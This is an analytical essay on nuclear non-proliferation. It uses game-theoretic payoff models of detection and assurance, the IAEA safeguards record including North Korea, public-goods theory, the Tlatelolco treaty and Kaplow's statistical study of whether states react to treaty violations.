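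Safeguards of some kind now apply almost everywhere. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts 192 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states, which offer selected plants for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular items. Far fewer states have the stronger assurance of the IAEA's "broader conclusion". The European Union's statement to the agency's board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), reports that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Guinea and Somalia have since brought both into force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the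 end of 2024.

Many of the states without the broader conclusion have little or no nuclear industry, so the gap is less alarming than it looks from the totals. But an agreement in force doesn't guarantee access. In 2025 the agency could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared.

### Adding detection to the payoffs

Let *d* be the probability that a secret programme comes to light early enough for the rival to match it. A state that builds while its rival abstains loses *c* in any case. With probability 1 − *d* it keeps its lead and gains *g*, and with probability *d* the rival catches up and the gain disappears. Building alone therefore yields (1 − *d*)*g* − *c* on average.

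The state that trusted its rival also does better than before. With probability *d* it spends *c* on its own bomb and avoids the loss, and otherwise it loses *l*. The table of payoffs becomes:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −(1 − *d*)*l* − *dc* |
| **State builds** | (1 − *d*)*g* − *c* | −*c* |

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, *g* was 5, *l* was 10 and *c* was 3. With no chance of detection, the payoff from building alone is 2, so each government builds even if it is certain the other won't. The payoff falls to −0.5 when the chance of detection, *d*, is 0.5, and to −2 when *d* is 0.8. Building alone becomes worse than mutual restraint when 5(1 − *d*) is less than 3, or *d* is greater than 0.4. Above that point the rivals are in an assurance game.

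Each government would still prefer to be the only nuclear power in the region, as Sagan's passage describes, but it can no longer expect to achieve this by building in secret. Inspections can therefore help even two governments that are willing to cheat each other. The promises and friendly signals discussed earlier could help only governments that already preferred mutual restraint.

Detection also lowers the trust threshold. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, the expected payoffs are:

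- if the state restrains itself: −(1 − *p*)[(1 − *d*)*l* + *dc*]
- if it builds: *p*[(1 − *d*)*g* − *c*] − (1 − *p*)*c*

Restraint is at least as good as building when

*p*[*c* − (1 − *d*)*g*] ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*l* − *c*).

The left side is what the state saves by restraint if its rival is honest, and the right side is what it risks if its rival is not. Provided that *c* is greater than (1 − *d*)*g*, this rearranges to

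*p* ≥ *p\** = (1 − *d*)(*l* − *c*) / [(1 − *d*)(*l* − *c*) + *c* − (1 − *d*)*g*].

With the same payoffs, the threshold is 0.875 when *d* is 0.5, about 0.41 when *d* is 0.8, and about 0.22 when *d* is 0.9. A government that expects inspectors to catch nine out of ten secret programmes in time can be better off holding back even if it thinks its neighbour is probably cheating.

Mutual building nevertheless remains an equilibrium as long as *d* is below 1, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and a government is sure that its rival is building. It gets −3 if it builds too, but an average of −3.7 if it waits for the alarm, because the alarm comes too late one time in ten. Good inspections make restraint possible and reduce the trust it requires, but two governments that both expect the worst can still both build. They also need a reason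 to expect restraint, such as a treaty that both have just signed.

The results also depend on the stakes. If *l* rises to 100 because a state fears for its survival, the threshold with *d* at 0.9 rises from 22% to about 80%. Inspections also have to be more reliable when the gain from cheating is larger. If being the only armed state is worth 30 instead of 5, they have to succeed more than 90% of the time before restraint is possible.

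Punishment can make up for weaker inspections. Suppose a state caught building alone also faces sanctions that lower its payoff by 5. Building alone is then worth 5(1 − *d*) − 3 − 5*d*, or 2 − 10*d*, and *d* needs to exceed only 0.2. False alarms raise the required *d*. If mistaken reports of cheating led both sides to build 5% of the time, mutual restraint would be worth −0.15 instead of 0, and without the sanctions *d* would have to exceed 0.43.

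*d* depends on the neighbour's ability to respond as well as on the inspectors' skill. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a secret programme and, if they find it, a 90% chance of finding it early, but the neighbour has only a 50% chance of being able to respond. Multiplying these gives a *d* of about 0.4, which is barely enough. For a country that could not build a bomb of its own, *d* is close to zero however good the inspectors are, so it needs protection instead. A security guarantee that reduced its loss from 10 to 2 would make staying unarmed better than spending 3 on a bomb, even if its rival had one.

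### North Korea's warning

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying four power reactors. As Peh and Park (2026) recount in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, North Korea did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992, although the treaty gives states eighteen months from the start of negotiations to conclude one. In the meantime it separated plutonium with no inspectors at the plant, so for more than six years its neighbours could learn very little from its membership.

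Inspectors then made six visits between May 1992 and February 1993. North Korea had declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples from the sealed boxes in which technicians handle plutonium. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so inspectors can date a separation from the ratio of the two. The samples indicated three operations between 1989 and 1991. Agency officials estimated that North Korea had separated between 7 and 14 kg, or roughly one to two significant quantities.

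The agency asked to see two waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused, even when the agency demanded a special inspection. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council. After the United States agreed to keep talking, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but the dispute continued and the inspectors left in March 1994.

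President Clinton's administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants but decided that the likely harm was too great. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for energy aid, relief from sanctions and an American assurance against nuclear attack. The agreement confined inspectors almost entirely to the frozen sites at Yongbyon, and a secret uranium enrichment programme came to light only in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. It argued that it could skip the usual three months' notice because it had already served all but a day of it in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

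Peh and Park argue that part of the NPT worked in this case, which many people cite as proof that the treaty failed. The treaty and the agency cannot force a state to comply, but they are meant to detect violations, and in 1993 they did. The Security Council based its first resolution on the agency's finding rather than on American intelligence, and the finding gave the United States grounds for the talks that led to the freeze. Peh and Park also think that detection encourages compliance more generally, because it makes punishment easier to organise and shows states that others are keeping their promises.

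The warning was excellent if judged only by how much time it gave. The agency's board reported North Korea's violation almost ten years before the country withdrew and thirteen years before its first test, whereas Iraq had concealed its programme until it lost a war. The comparison supports Peh and Park's claim that inspectors with laboratory evidence can do much better than inspectors who check only the declared fuel.

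But the warning did not lead to a response that changed North Korea's choice. The Security Council could not agree on penalties, partly because China could veto them, and the United States would not risk a war. South Korea, the obvious rival, already had an American security guarantee and did not build a bomb. In terms of the payoff table, the programme came to light early, but nobody matched it or stopped it. The freeze did help by slowing the plutonium work. The inspectors' finding helped to start the bargain that produced the freeze, but did not determine its terms.

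Detection is also an imperfect measure of success, because we can count the violations that inspectors found but not the ones they missed. A record of exposed violators could mean that inspections work well or that cheating is common. Peh and Park acknowledge Iraq as a breakdown and note that the agency did not discover Iran's sites at Natanz and Arak by itself. Iranian opposition groups revealed them in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed them. Much of the warning in *d* comes from spies, satellites and defectors, and inspectors turn it into evidence that other governments will accept.

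### When inspectors see too much

Many rivals have refused inspections that might have helped both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute these refusals to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. Inspectors who search a military base for a hidden laboratory also learn where the air defences are. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

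The payoffs used here can represent this trade-off. If two rivals fail to agree, both build and get −3. Each will accept inspections only if the resulting exposure lowers its payoff by less than 3, and the inspections will work only if they raise *d* above 0.4. If every method that raises *d* that far reveals secrets worth more than 3, the rivals cannot agree, even though both governments would prefer a region with no bombs.

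Iraq's suspicion in the 1990s that inspections were being used for spying turned out to be correct. American intelligence used the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the same organisations. A government that feared a coup or an invasion had reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had few weapons left to hide. North Korea made a related complaint when it demanded that inspectors also visit American bases in South Korea.

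One reply is that inspections can be arranged to limit what inspectors see. Peh and Park describe the IAEA's strict confidentiality rules and its use of "managed access", which lets a state protect sensitive information during a visit. For example, the state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors to certain rooms while they take the samples they need. A second reply is that ordinary safeguards expose little of military value. A neighbour would learn almost nothing about how to defeat a state's army from the number of fuel rods in its power station. The trade-off becomes serious when inspectors want to enter undeclared military sites, and Iraq showed that they may need to.

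### The uses of doubt

A government may also refuse inspections because it wants others to wonder whether it is armed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyses this choice for a small power facing a big power that might attack it. If the possibility of a bomb is enough to deter an attack, the small power has less need to build one. Inspections would remove the doubt, and an unarmed state would then have to choose between being visibly defenceless and acquiring the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity can therefore reduce proliferation and even leave both sides better off.

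Suppose the big power will attack only if it thinks the chance that its target has a nuclear weapon is below 20%. If everyone puts that chance at 30% for a small power, the small power is safe without building a weapon. If inspectors then certify that it has none, the chance falls to zero and the small power is no longer safe.

Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned this way about Iran. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. His case also shows that a big power may attack because it is unsure what it faces, a danger Baliga and Sjöström include in their model. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no nuclear weapons programme.

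The argument is also weaker for two unarmed neighbours than for a small power facing a big one, because doubt that protects a state from a superpower may start the local arms race that inspections are meant to prevent. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, only the small power decides whether to acquire weapons, but a regional rival that sees a 30% chance of a bomb across the border can respond by building one. With the payoffs used here and *d* at 0.8, the rival might tolerate that 30% chance, because it needs to be only 41% confident of restraint. But refusing inspections would also lower *d*, and at 0.5 the rival would need to be 87.5% confident, so it would build.

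### Who else should know?

The argument for early warning depends on the assumption that whoever discovers a secret programme will tell the states it threatens, but governments often have reasons not to. Peh and Park mention one, the "disclosure dilemma", in which a government holds evidence of a violation but fears that releasing it would reveal its sources. The IAEA's confidentiality rules partly address this by letting governments pass on intelligence with less risk.

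In 2018 the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson identified another reason to keep quiet about a nuclear violation, which is that publicity can encourage other states to commit their own. A state that learns its neighbour has a bomb may build one in self-defence, and states further away may conclude that breaking the rules is more common and less shameful than they had thought. A government that wants to limit the spread of nuclear weapons should therefore publicise a violation that it can reverse or that others are unlikely to copy. If the violator will not back down and its neighbours would respond, the government does better to keep quiet.

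Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with declassified American records. The United States concealed what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It publicised the programmes of South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, where it expected pressure to work. It also publicised those of Argentina and Brazil, where it did not expect it to but thought a reaction was unlikely. In 1969 American officials concluded that they could not make Israel give up its nuclear weapons and worried that Arab states would seek their own or ask for Soviet protection. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons.

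These records support part of the argument from neighbours, because they show that American officials believed one state's bomb could prompt another's. They do not show that the neighbours would have built one. Officials may also have kept quiet for other reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment over a friendly government they could not control. Carnegie and Carson concluded that protecting allies could not fully explain the secrecy, because the United States also concealed the programmes of India and Iraq.

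Concealment creates a problem for *d*. If a state expects whoever discovers its program to keep the secret, it won't expect its rivals to match it, so building becomes more attractive. Before anyone cheats, a government that opposes proliferation wants everyone to believe it will expose every violation. But once it finds a violation it cannot reverse, it is tempted to hide what it found. Rivals can foresee this, so they learn less when that government reports nothing wrong than they would from an observer that always told the truth.

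International inspections help because the IAEA must report its findings to a board of many governments, so a single power cannot easily suppress them. This independence may matter as much to a nervous neighbour as the inspectors' cameras. But the agency is not fully independent, because it still relies on governments for many of its leads about undeclared sites, and a government that wants to hide a programme can withhold them.

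## Is nuclear restraint a public good?

When inspectors expose a secret weapons programme, every government the weapons could reach is warned, including those that did nothing to help. Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of watching a meteor shower in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Public goods that cost something are hard to supply because each beneficiary is tempted to free-ride, or enjoy the good while others pay for it. A government can get around this problem at home by taxing its citizens, as it does to pay for an army, but no authority can tax governments to supply the goods they share.

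Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter on "mutual restraint", or agreements about what states ought not to do. Barrett counts preventing nuclear proliferation as a global public good, along with preventing climate change and pandemics. Restraint differs from most public goods because a state supplies it by not building nuclear weapons, which takes no effort for many states.

Calling restraint a public good usually implies that states will supply too little of it, since each would rather leave it to the others. The assurance argument implies that states will supply it willingly if they trust their neighbours to do the same. Which of these is right depends partly on whether the good is a state's own restraint, the information that inspectors produce, or the punishment of violators.

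### Who can free-ride on what

Nuclear restraint is a public good because it is both non-rival and non-excludable. If Brazil has no bomb, Uruguay's safety from a Brazilian bomb takes nothing away from Paraguay's. Brazil also cannot stay unarmed for Uruguay's benefit alone, because a bomb built against Paraguay could also reach Uruguay. The free-rider is a state that builds a bomb while its neighbours abstain. *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Lee and Nacht, 2020) describes a state that cheats in this way as enjoying the rewards of treaty membership, including help with nuclear energy, until somebody uncovers its programme.

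A state is tempted to free-ride on its neighbours' restraint only if it would gain from being the only one with a bomb. A factory owner always saves money by leaving out a pollution filter, but a government content with its borders may not want a bomb even if its neighbours have none. Restraint can therefore be a public good without anyone wanting to free-ride on it.

Information from inspections is harder to classify. Many governments can use the IAEA's conclusions at once, but the agency could withhold them from some, as it already withholds the details of plants. Argentina and Brazil could have kept their joint inspectorate's findings to themselves. Inspection results are public only because governments have agreed to share them. Once results are shared, states can benefit without contributing. Israel learns something from inspections in Egypt and Iran, but has never opened its own reactor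 at Dimona to the agency. A government can also free-ride by keeping its own intelligence secret while others risk exposing their sources by sharing theirs.

Punishing violators fits the usual account of free-riding best. If sanctions persuade a government to give up its programme, all its neighbours are safer, whether or not they gave up any trade. According to Barrett's chapter, one country may supply an all-or-nothing good like this alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose stopping a violator costs 10 and is worth 12 to the United States and 2 to each of twenty other countries. The United States has reason to act alone, and the others can benefit without contributing. If the benefit to the United States is only 8, no country will act alone, although the total benefit of 48 is almost five times the cost.

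Barrett thinks countries will often manage to combine their efforts in such a case, and cites the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. But in 1993 and 1994, the Security Council could not agree on penalties against North Korea. Sanctions are also easier to undermine than a military campaign, because a country that keeps trading with the violator can pick up the business that others have given up. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution, where cuts by some countries give dirty industries an advantage in the countries that don't make them.

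Nearly all states have joined the NPT, even if they could enjoy their neighbours' restraint without joining. One reason is that the treaty also offers benefits that governments can withhold from outsiders, such as nuclear technology and some nuclear powers' promises not to attack members with nuclear weapons. According to Lee and Nacht, every state except South Sudan, founded in 2011, has either joined the treaty or sought the bomb. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, credits these penalties, which applied once enough countries had signed, with solving both the free-rider problem and the assurance problem. Unlike the Montreal penalties, the NPT's rewards have the weakness that a state can collect them while secretly working on a bomb, as Iraq did.

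Anomaly also accuses Barrett of stretching the idea of a public good to cover things that not everyone wants, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. The objection partly applies to nuclear restraint. A government that wants a bomb for conquest would be worse off if everyone abstained, and a state that relies on an ally's bomb may not want the ally to give it up. Restraint is most clearly a public good among rivals who would each prefer a region with no bombs to one full of them. The argument from neighbours also depends on that preference.

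Another of Anomaly's objections concerns human rights. If abuses harm people abroad only by distressing them, covering up a massacre would be an easy way to supply the public good. Anomaly means this as a reason to reject Barrett's reasoning, but American officials did something similar when they kept quiet about Israel's bomb.

### The weakest contributor

Barrett's chapter also sorts public goods by whose effort determines how much of the good there is. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on everyone's total effort, because a tonne saved in one country is as useful as a tonne saved in another. Other goods need only the best single effort, as with the polio vaccines that were developed in the United States and protect children everywhere. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it.

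Keeping a region free of nuclear weapons requires restraint from every state, just as eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it. Detecting a secret weapons program depends more on the best single effort, since one defector with documents, or one sample from a sealed box, may be enough to warn everybody.

The weakest contributor may not cooperate even when a good depends on it. Barrett asks whether the last country with a disease would find it worth eliminating after all the others had done so. If it would, countries need only coordinate. If it wouldn't, even though all would be better off without the disease, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The two nuclear games likewise differ in whether a state would still want the bomb if no one else had it.

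Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough to eradicate smallpox. International assistance of about $100 million helped save the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet the campaign nearly failed, because some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease and rich ones gave little beyond their compulsory contributions. Money is less likely to solve the nuclear problem, because the country most likely to break a region's restraint may be one of its richest. Such a country, with reactors, engineers and a powerful enemy, is more likely to want protection than a subsidy.

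States that cannot rely on the weakest contributor may also insure themselves against its failure. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Latent nuclear capability, such as an enrichment plant, is similar insurance against a neighbour's bomb, but unlike a vaccine stockpile, it may frighten the neighbour.

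Nuclear restraint differs from smallpox eradication after the first failure. Everyone had to keep vaccinating as long as any smallpox remained. But in a region of ten states, one nuclear-armed state is worse than none and much safer than ten, so restraint by the other nine is still valuable. The first state's bomb undoes that restraint only if the others respond by building their own.

### From two states to ten

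With many states, each government may care about how many others have built the bomb. The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices like this, in which people act once enough others have. Suppose a region has ten states, A to J, and each tolerates a certain number of other nuclear-armed states before it builds. A tolerates none, B tolerates one, and so on up to J, which tolerates nine. C, for example, tolerates two, so it will build once three others have.

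Suppose a new leader in A wants the prestige of a bomb and builds one, although no other state in the region has one. B tolerates one bomb and does nothing. The other states are even more tolerant, so the region ends up with one nuclear-armed state.

J's tolerance is as high as nine because a nuclear-armed ally protects it. Suppose the ally had withdrawn its protection before A built the bomb, and J's tolerance had fallen to zero, with everything else unchanged.

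| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs tolerated, with J protected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Bombs tolerated, without protection for J | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Order of building, without protection for J | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 2nd |

A's bomb leads J to build one. B now sees two bombs, one more than it tolerates, so it builds too. C then sees three, and the process continues until all ten states are armed. The number of bombs has risen from one to ten, although the average tolerance has fallen only from 4.5 to 3.6.

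It also matters whose tolerance changes. If B's had fallen to zero instead of J's, A and B would have built, and C, which tolerates two, would have stopped the spread. The average tolerance is therefore a poor guide to whether a region is stable. We would need to know whether the sequence of tolerances has a gap wide enough to stop the spread, and governments have good reason to conceal their tolerances.

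The model leaves out that states may try to deter the first violator, as two rivals can by each threatening to build a bomb if the other does. Barrett's chapter explains why such threats become less credible as the number of countries grows. A country that punishes a violator by withdrawing its own cooperation also loses some of the benefits of cooperating with everyone else. In the nuclear case, a state that answered A's bomb with its own would alarm eight neighbours that had kept their promises, and some of them might arm against it. It might therefore decide not to retaliate, and A could foresee this.

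How many countries can sustain cooperation depends on the problem. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) analyses prisoner's dilemmas with many players and finds that full cooperation can be unsustainable among three countries in some cases and sustainable among 200 in others. We therefore cannot judge from the size of the NPT's membership alone whether its members can hold one another to the treaty.

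### Near and distant bombs

The ten states treat every bomb in the region as equally alarming. Real governments have more reason to fear a rival across the border than a distant country they have no quarrel with. If J were far away and cared only about bombs near home, A's bomb would not worry it, and the spread would never start. Restraint would then be a regional public good, shared mainly by the countries that a new arsenal could threaten. Barrett thinks regional goods are generally easier to supply than global ones because fewer countries share them.

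Some benefits of restraint extend beyond the region. Ford, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, lists the dangers of a state's withdrawal from the NPT. Several are local, such as aggression against neighbours and pressure on other states in the region to build their own weapons. But a new nuclear power could also pass weapons or technology to distant governments or terrorists. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, making a bomb cheaper for governments that had no reason to fear Pakistan. A distant violation may also make inspections and penalties look weaker everywhere, which is why Kaplow tests whether states react to violations in general or mainly to those of their rivals.

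Wider membership of the NPT can reassure a government about its own rival only if the rival is among the new members, or if a larger treaty is better at detecting and punishing cheats. Pakistan, for example, learns nothing about India when a Pacific island joins. Defenders of the treaty sometimes overlook these conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, writes that as more states join, each should become more confident that its neighbour or adversary is not building a bomb.

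### A treaty that waited for everyone

Latin American governments wrote the condition "only if the others do" into the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. The treaty opened for signature in Mexico City on 14 February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. Under Article 28, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1967 Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, it would take effect only after all eligible states in the region had ratified it and concluded safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Outside countries with territories there, such as Britain and the Netherlands, also had to ratify one protocol, and every nuclear power had to ratify another, promising to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

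Under this default, a cautious government could ratify without trusting its neighbours, because the treaty would not bind it until all of them had ratified too. It would need to trust them only after that, when they could break the treaty in secret, a danger the safeguards agreements were meant to address. The default did not screen out dishonest governments, since a state that planned to cheat could ratify on the same terms.

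However, any one government could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. Cuba, whose main quarrel was with the United States, did not ratify it until 23 October 2002. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, gives that date for the treaty's full entry into force throughout the region. Without an exception to the requirement that every government ratify, Latin America would have waited more than 35 years for the treaty to take effect.

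Article 28 therefore let any signatory waive some or all of the conditions, and the treaty applied to that state once any remaining conditions were met. It took effect for the first states in 1968, and once it was in force for eleven, Mexico had to call a meeting to set up a regional agency. By January 1989 it covered 23 states, according to *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*. The waiver turned one decision that needed everyone's consent into a series of separate decisions. The most trusting governments could go first and make it easier for others to follow, as in the ten-state example, but with restraint spreading instead of bombs.

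The two states with the largest nuclear industries were among the last to commit. Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the conditions, and Argentina signed but did not ratify, so the treaty bound neither until 1994. It is hard to say how much of this delay the clause caused. It gave Brazil a respectable way to support the treaty without being bound by it, but if Brazil had been forced to accept the treaty at once or reject it, it might have stayed out altogether.

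The conditions also delayed part of the ban at sea. The IAEA's text of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)* at first applied only to the territory of the states it bound, including their territorial waters. The treaty was to cover a much larger zone in the western hemisphere only once all the conditions had been met.

Under Article 28, if a new nuclear power emerges after the treaty is in force throughout the region, a state that has not waived the condition about nuclear powers can ask to suspend the treaty for itself until the newcomer ratifies the protocol. The threshold is one new nuclear state anywhere in the world. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, four years after Cuba ratified, and no Latin American country suspended the treaty. This fits the idea that distant violators matter less, but it is weak evidence because states that had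 waived the condition had also given up the right to suspend.

Other regions have since set up nuclear-weapon-free zones. In *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026) count five treaties in force, covering Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Together with Mongolia, which declared itself a single-state zone, the treaties cover 120 of the world's 195 countries. Only the Central Asian treaty requires all its members to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, so it gives neighbours more information as well as a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

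Samuel and colleagues argue that nuclear-weapon-free zones keep conventional rivalries from becoming nuclear ones, and that this effect is easy to underrate because it consists of things that did not happen. But crediting the zones for the absence of arms races can also overstate their effect, since most members never tried to build a bomb. There is no such zone in the Middle East, South Asia or on the Korean peninsula, where rivals have had the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons. Zones may prevent local arms races, or they may form mainly where an arms race was already unlikely.

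### What each model predicts

If restraint is a free-rider problem, some states will start secret weapons programmes while their rivals abstain. If it is an assurance problem, a state will abstain as long as it believes its rivals are abstaining too.

Both models predict that a state will build a bomb after its rival does, so we cannot use a sequence like the one from China to India to Pakistan to decide which model is right. We also cannot decide from cases where two neighbours both go without the bomb. We would expect this in an assurance game, but also if neither state wanted a bomb, or if only the fear of being caught by inspectors kept both from cheating. Better evidence would come from states that started programmes when they had good reason to believe that no rival had one.

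Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, notes that giving up the bomb by treaty has a downside for every state, because nobody can foresee future threats, and yet most states have done it. This counts against a simple free-rider account, in which most states would leave restraint to others. Free-riding more convincingly explains why governments respond weakly to violations. A state may be happy to forgo nuclear weapons as long as its neighbours do, but still leave it to others to stop a neighbour that pursues them.

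## Do states build when their rivals build?

If rivals abstain from nuclear weapons because they trust each other to abstain, a state should be more likely to start a weapons programme when a rival has one, a response that political scientists call reactive proliferation. It should also be less likely to start one when it has reason to think that other NPT members are keeping their promises.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four already had them, and nine have them now, although dozens have the money and expertise to build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the American think tank CSIS. If every bomb had prompted another, many more countries would have them. Perhaps few states react to a rival's bomb, or perhaps the Non-Proliferation Treaty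 prevented most of the programmes that others would have reacted to. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing many countries over many years.

### Kaplow's test of the treaty's record

Kaplow tests whether members' restraint depends on how well the treaty has been working. In Kaplow's theory, each state will comply only if enough of the others do. Suppose a government will forgo nuclear weapons as long as it thinks at least 95% of members are doing the same. When it joins, the inspections seem strong enough that it expects 98% to comply. Several secret programmes then come to light, its estimate falls to 93%, and it starts its own. A country with no enemies and no nuclear engineers might comply whatever others did, while a threatened country with a large nuclear industry might demand almost perfect compliance.

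Kaplow supports this premise with the UN inquiry of 1962, writing that most of the 62 governments that replied would give up the bomb only if their neighbours did. A smaller share of the 44 replies in the UN Disarmament Commission's addendum set that condition, but Kaplow's total includes governments outside that group. In any case, states' later actions are better evidence than their replies to the UN.

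The data cover NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states. Each observation is one country in one year, and the sample ranges from 4,774 to 5,662 observations, depending on which other factors the model includes. Kaplow counts a member as a violator in any year it was seeking nuclear weapons, and ignores lesser breaches such as late paperwork. The treaty's track record is the number of violators in a given year minus the number three years earlier, and it ranges from −3 (best) to 4 (worst).

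Kaplow uses a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a state has a weapons programme. A probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 4, which is a probability of one in three. The table translates the coefficients from the models that estimate each factor's effect separately.

| Change | Logit coefficient | Odds that a state has a programme |
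|---|---|---|
| Track record worsens by one violator | 0.64 to 0.74 | Roughly double |
| A rival has a programme or a bomb | 0.71 to 1.24, not statistically significant | Double or triple, but possibly no change |
| Full inspections cover one more percentage point of members | −0.36 to −0.44 | Fall by 30% to 35% |
| Reduced inspections cover one more percentage point of members | 0.30 to 0.39 | Rise by 36% to 47% |

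The states with reduced inspections have a small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries that declare very little nuclear material. The original version gave the IAEA no way to check that a country qualified.

The track record result is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern. It holds whether Kaplow measures the trend over one year or five, and also when the dates of weapons programmes come from a different dataset.

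Doubling the odds of having a programme raises a 1% chance to about 2%, but a 30% chance to 46%. Kaplow finds that, for a state that otherwise resembles past violators, a change from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one is associated with an increase of about 25 percentage points in that chance. For most members, the change is negligible. This difference is only weak evidence that threatened states pay more attention to violations, because a logit model produces it automatically whenever one group starts close to zero. It is still consistent with the idea that the treaty reassures a worried minority and makes little difference to everyone else.

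### What the result for rivals means

The argument from neighbours depends most directly on the second row of the table, where Kaplow's estimate is positive but very uncertain. In the model with the most controls, the 95% range runs from a 60% fall in the odds to a tenfold rise. This result is compatible with both no reaction to rivals' programmes and a very strong one, so we cannot conclude from it that states ignore those programmes.

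The measure is also crude. It counts a state as having a nuclear rival if the rival is seeking the bomb or already has it, so it treats a government that has lived beside a nuclear power for thirty years the same as one whose neighbour started a programme last month. The argument predicts a reaction mainly in the second case. Because the main models include only NPT members, they also leave out Pakistan, which people often cite as the clearest example of a country responding to a rival's bomb.

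Earlier studies included states outside the treaty. Singh and Way (2004) followed countries from 1945 to 2000 and distinguished between exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Jo and Gartzke (2007) distinguished between having a programme and possessing a weapon. Both studies, and Philipp Bleek's 2010 work, examined why states want the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists long-running rivalries and military disputes among the factors this research associates with proliferation.

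A rival's large army may be enough to make a state want a nuclear weapon, even if the rival has no nuclear programme. A link between rivalry and proliferation therefore supports the idea that states arm against threats, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would abstain if their rivals did. In an assurance game, a state's decision to build must depend on whether its rival builds.

Bleek argued in a dissertation, *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation? Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall*, that states rarely build nuclear weapons in response to others doing so. Nicholas Miller disagreed with this growing consensus in *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014). Using American records from the period after China's first nuclear test in 1964, Miller argued that several governments had been closer to reacting than later scholars thought, and that the United States strengthened its policy against proliferation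 because it feared they would. If Miller is right that this fear helped prevent proliferation, counting the states that built bombs after a rival did will underestimate how many would have done so without outside pressure.

### Inspections and the treaty's record

Kaplow's theory also implies that a clean record should be more reassuring when inspections are strong. If inspectors can see little, ten years without a detected violation may mean only that cheats are good at hiding.

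To test this, Kaplow lets the effect of the track record vary with the share of members that accept full inspections. When the share is low, the record has no significant effect. When it is 25%, each additional violator in the three-year trend raises the odds of a programme by about 80%, and at 40% each one multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Strong inspections therefore increase both the damage from a bad record and the reassurance from a good one.

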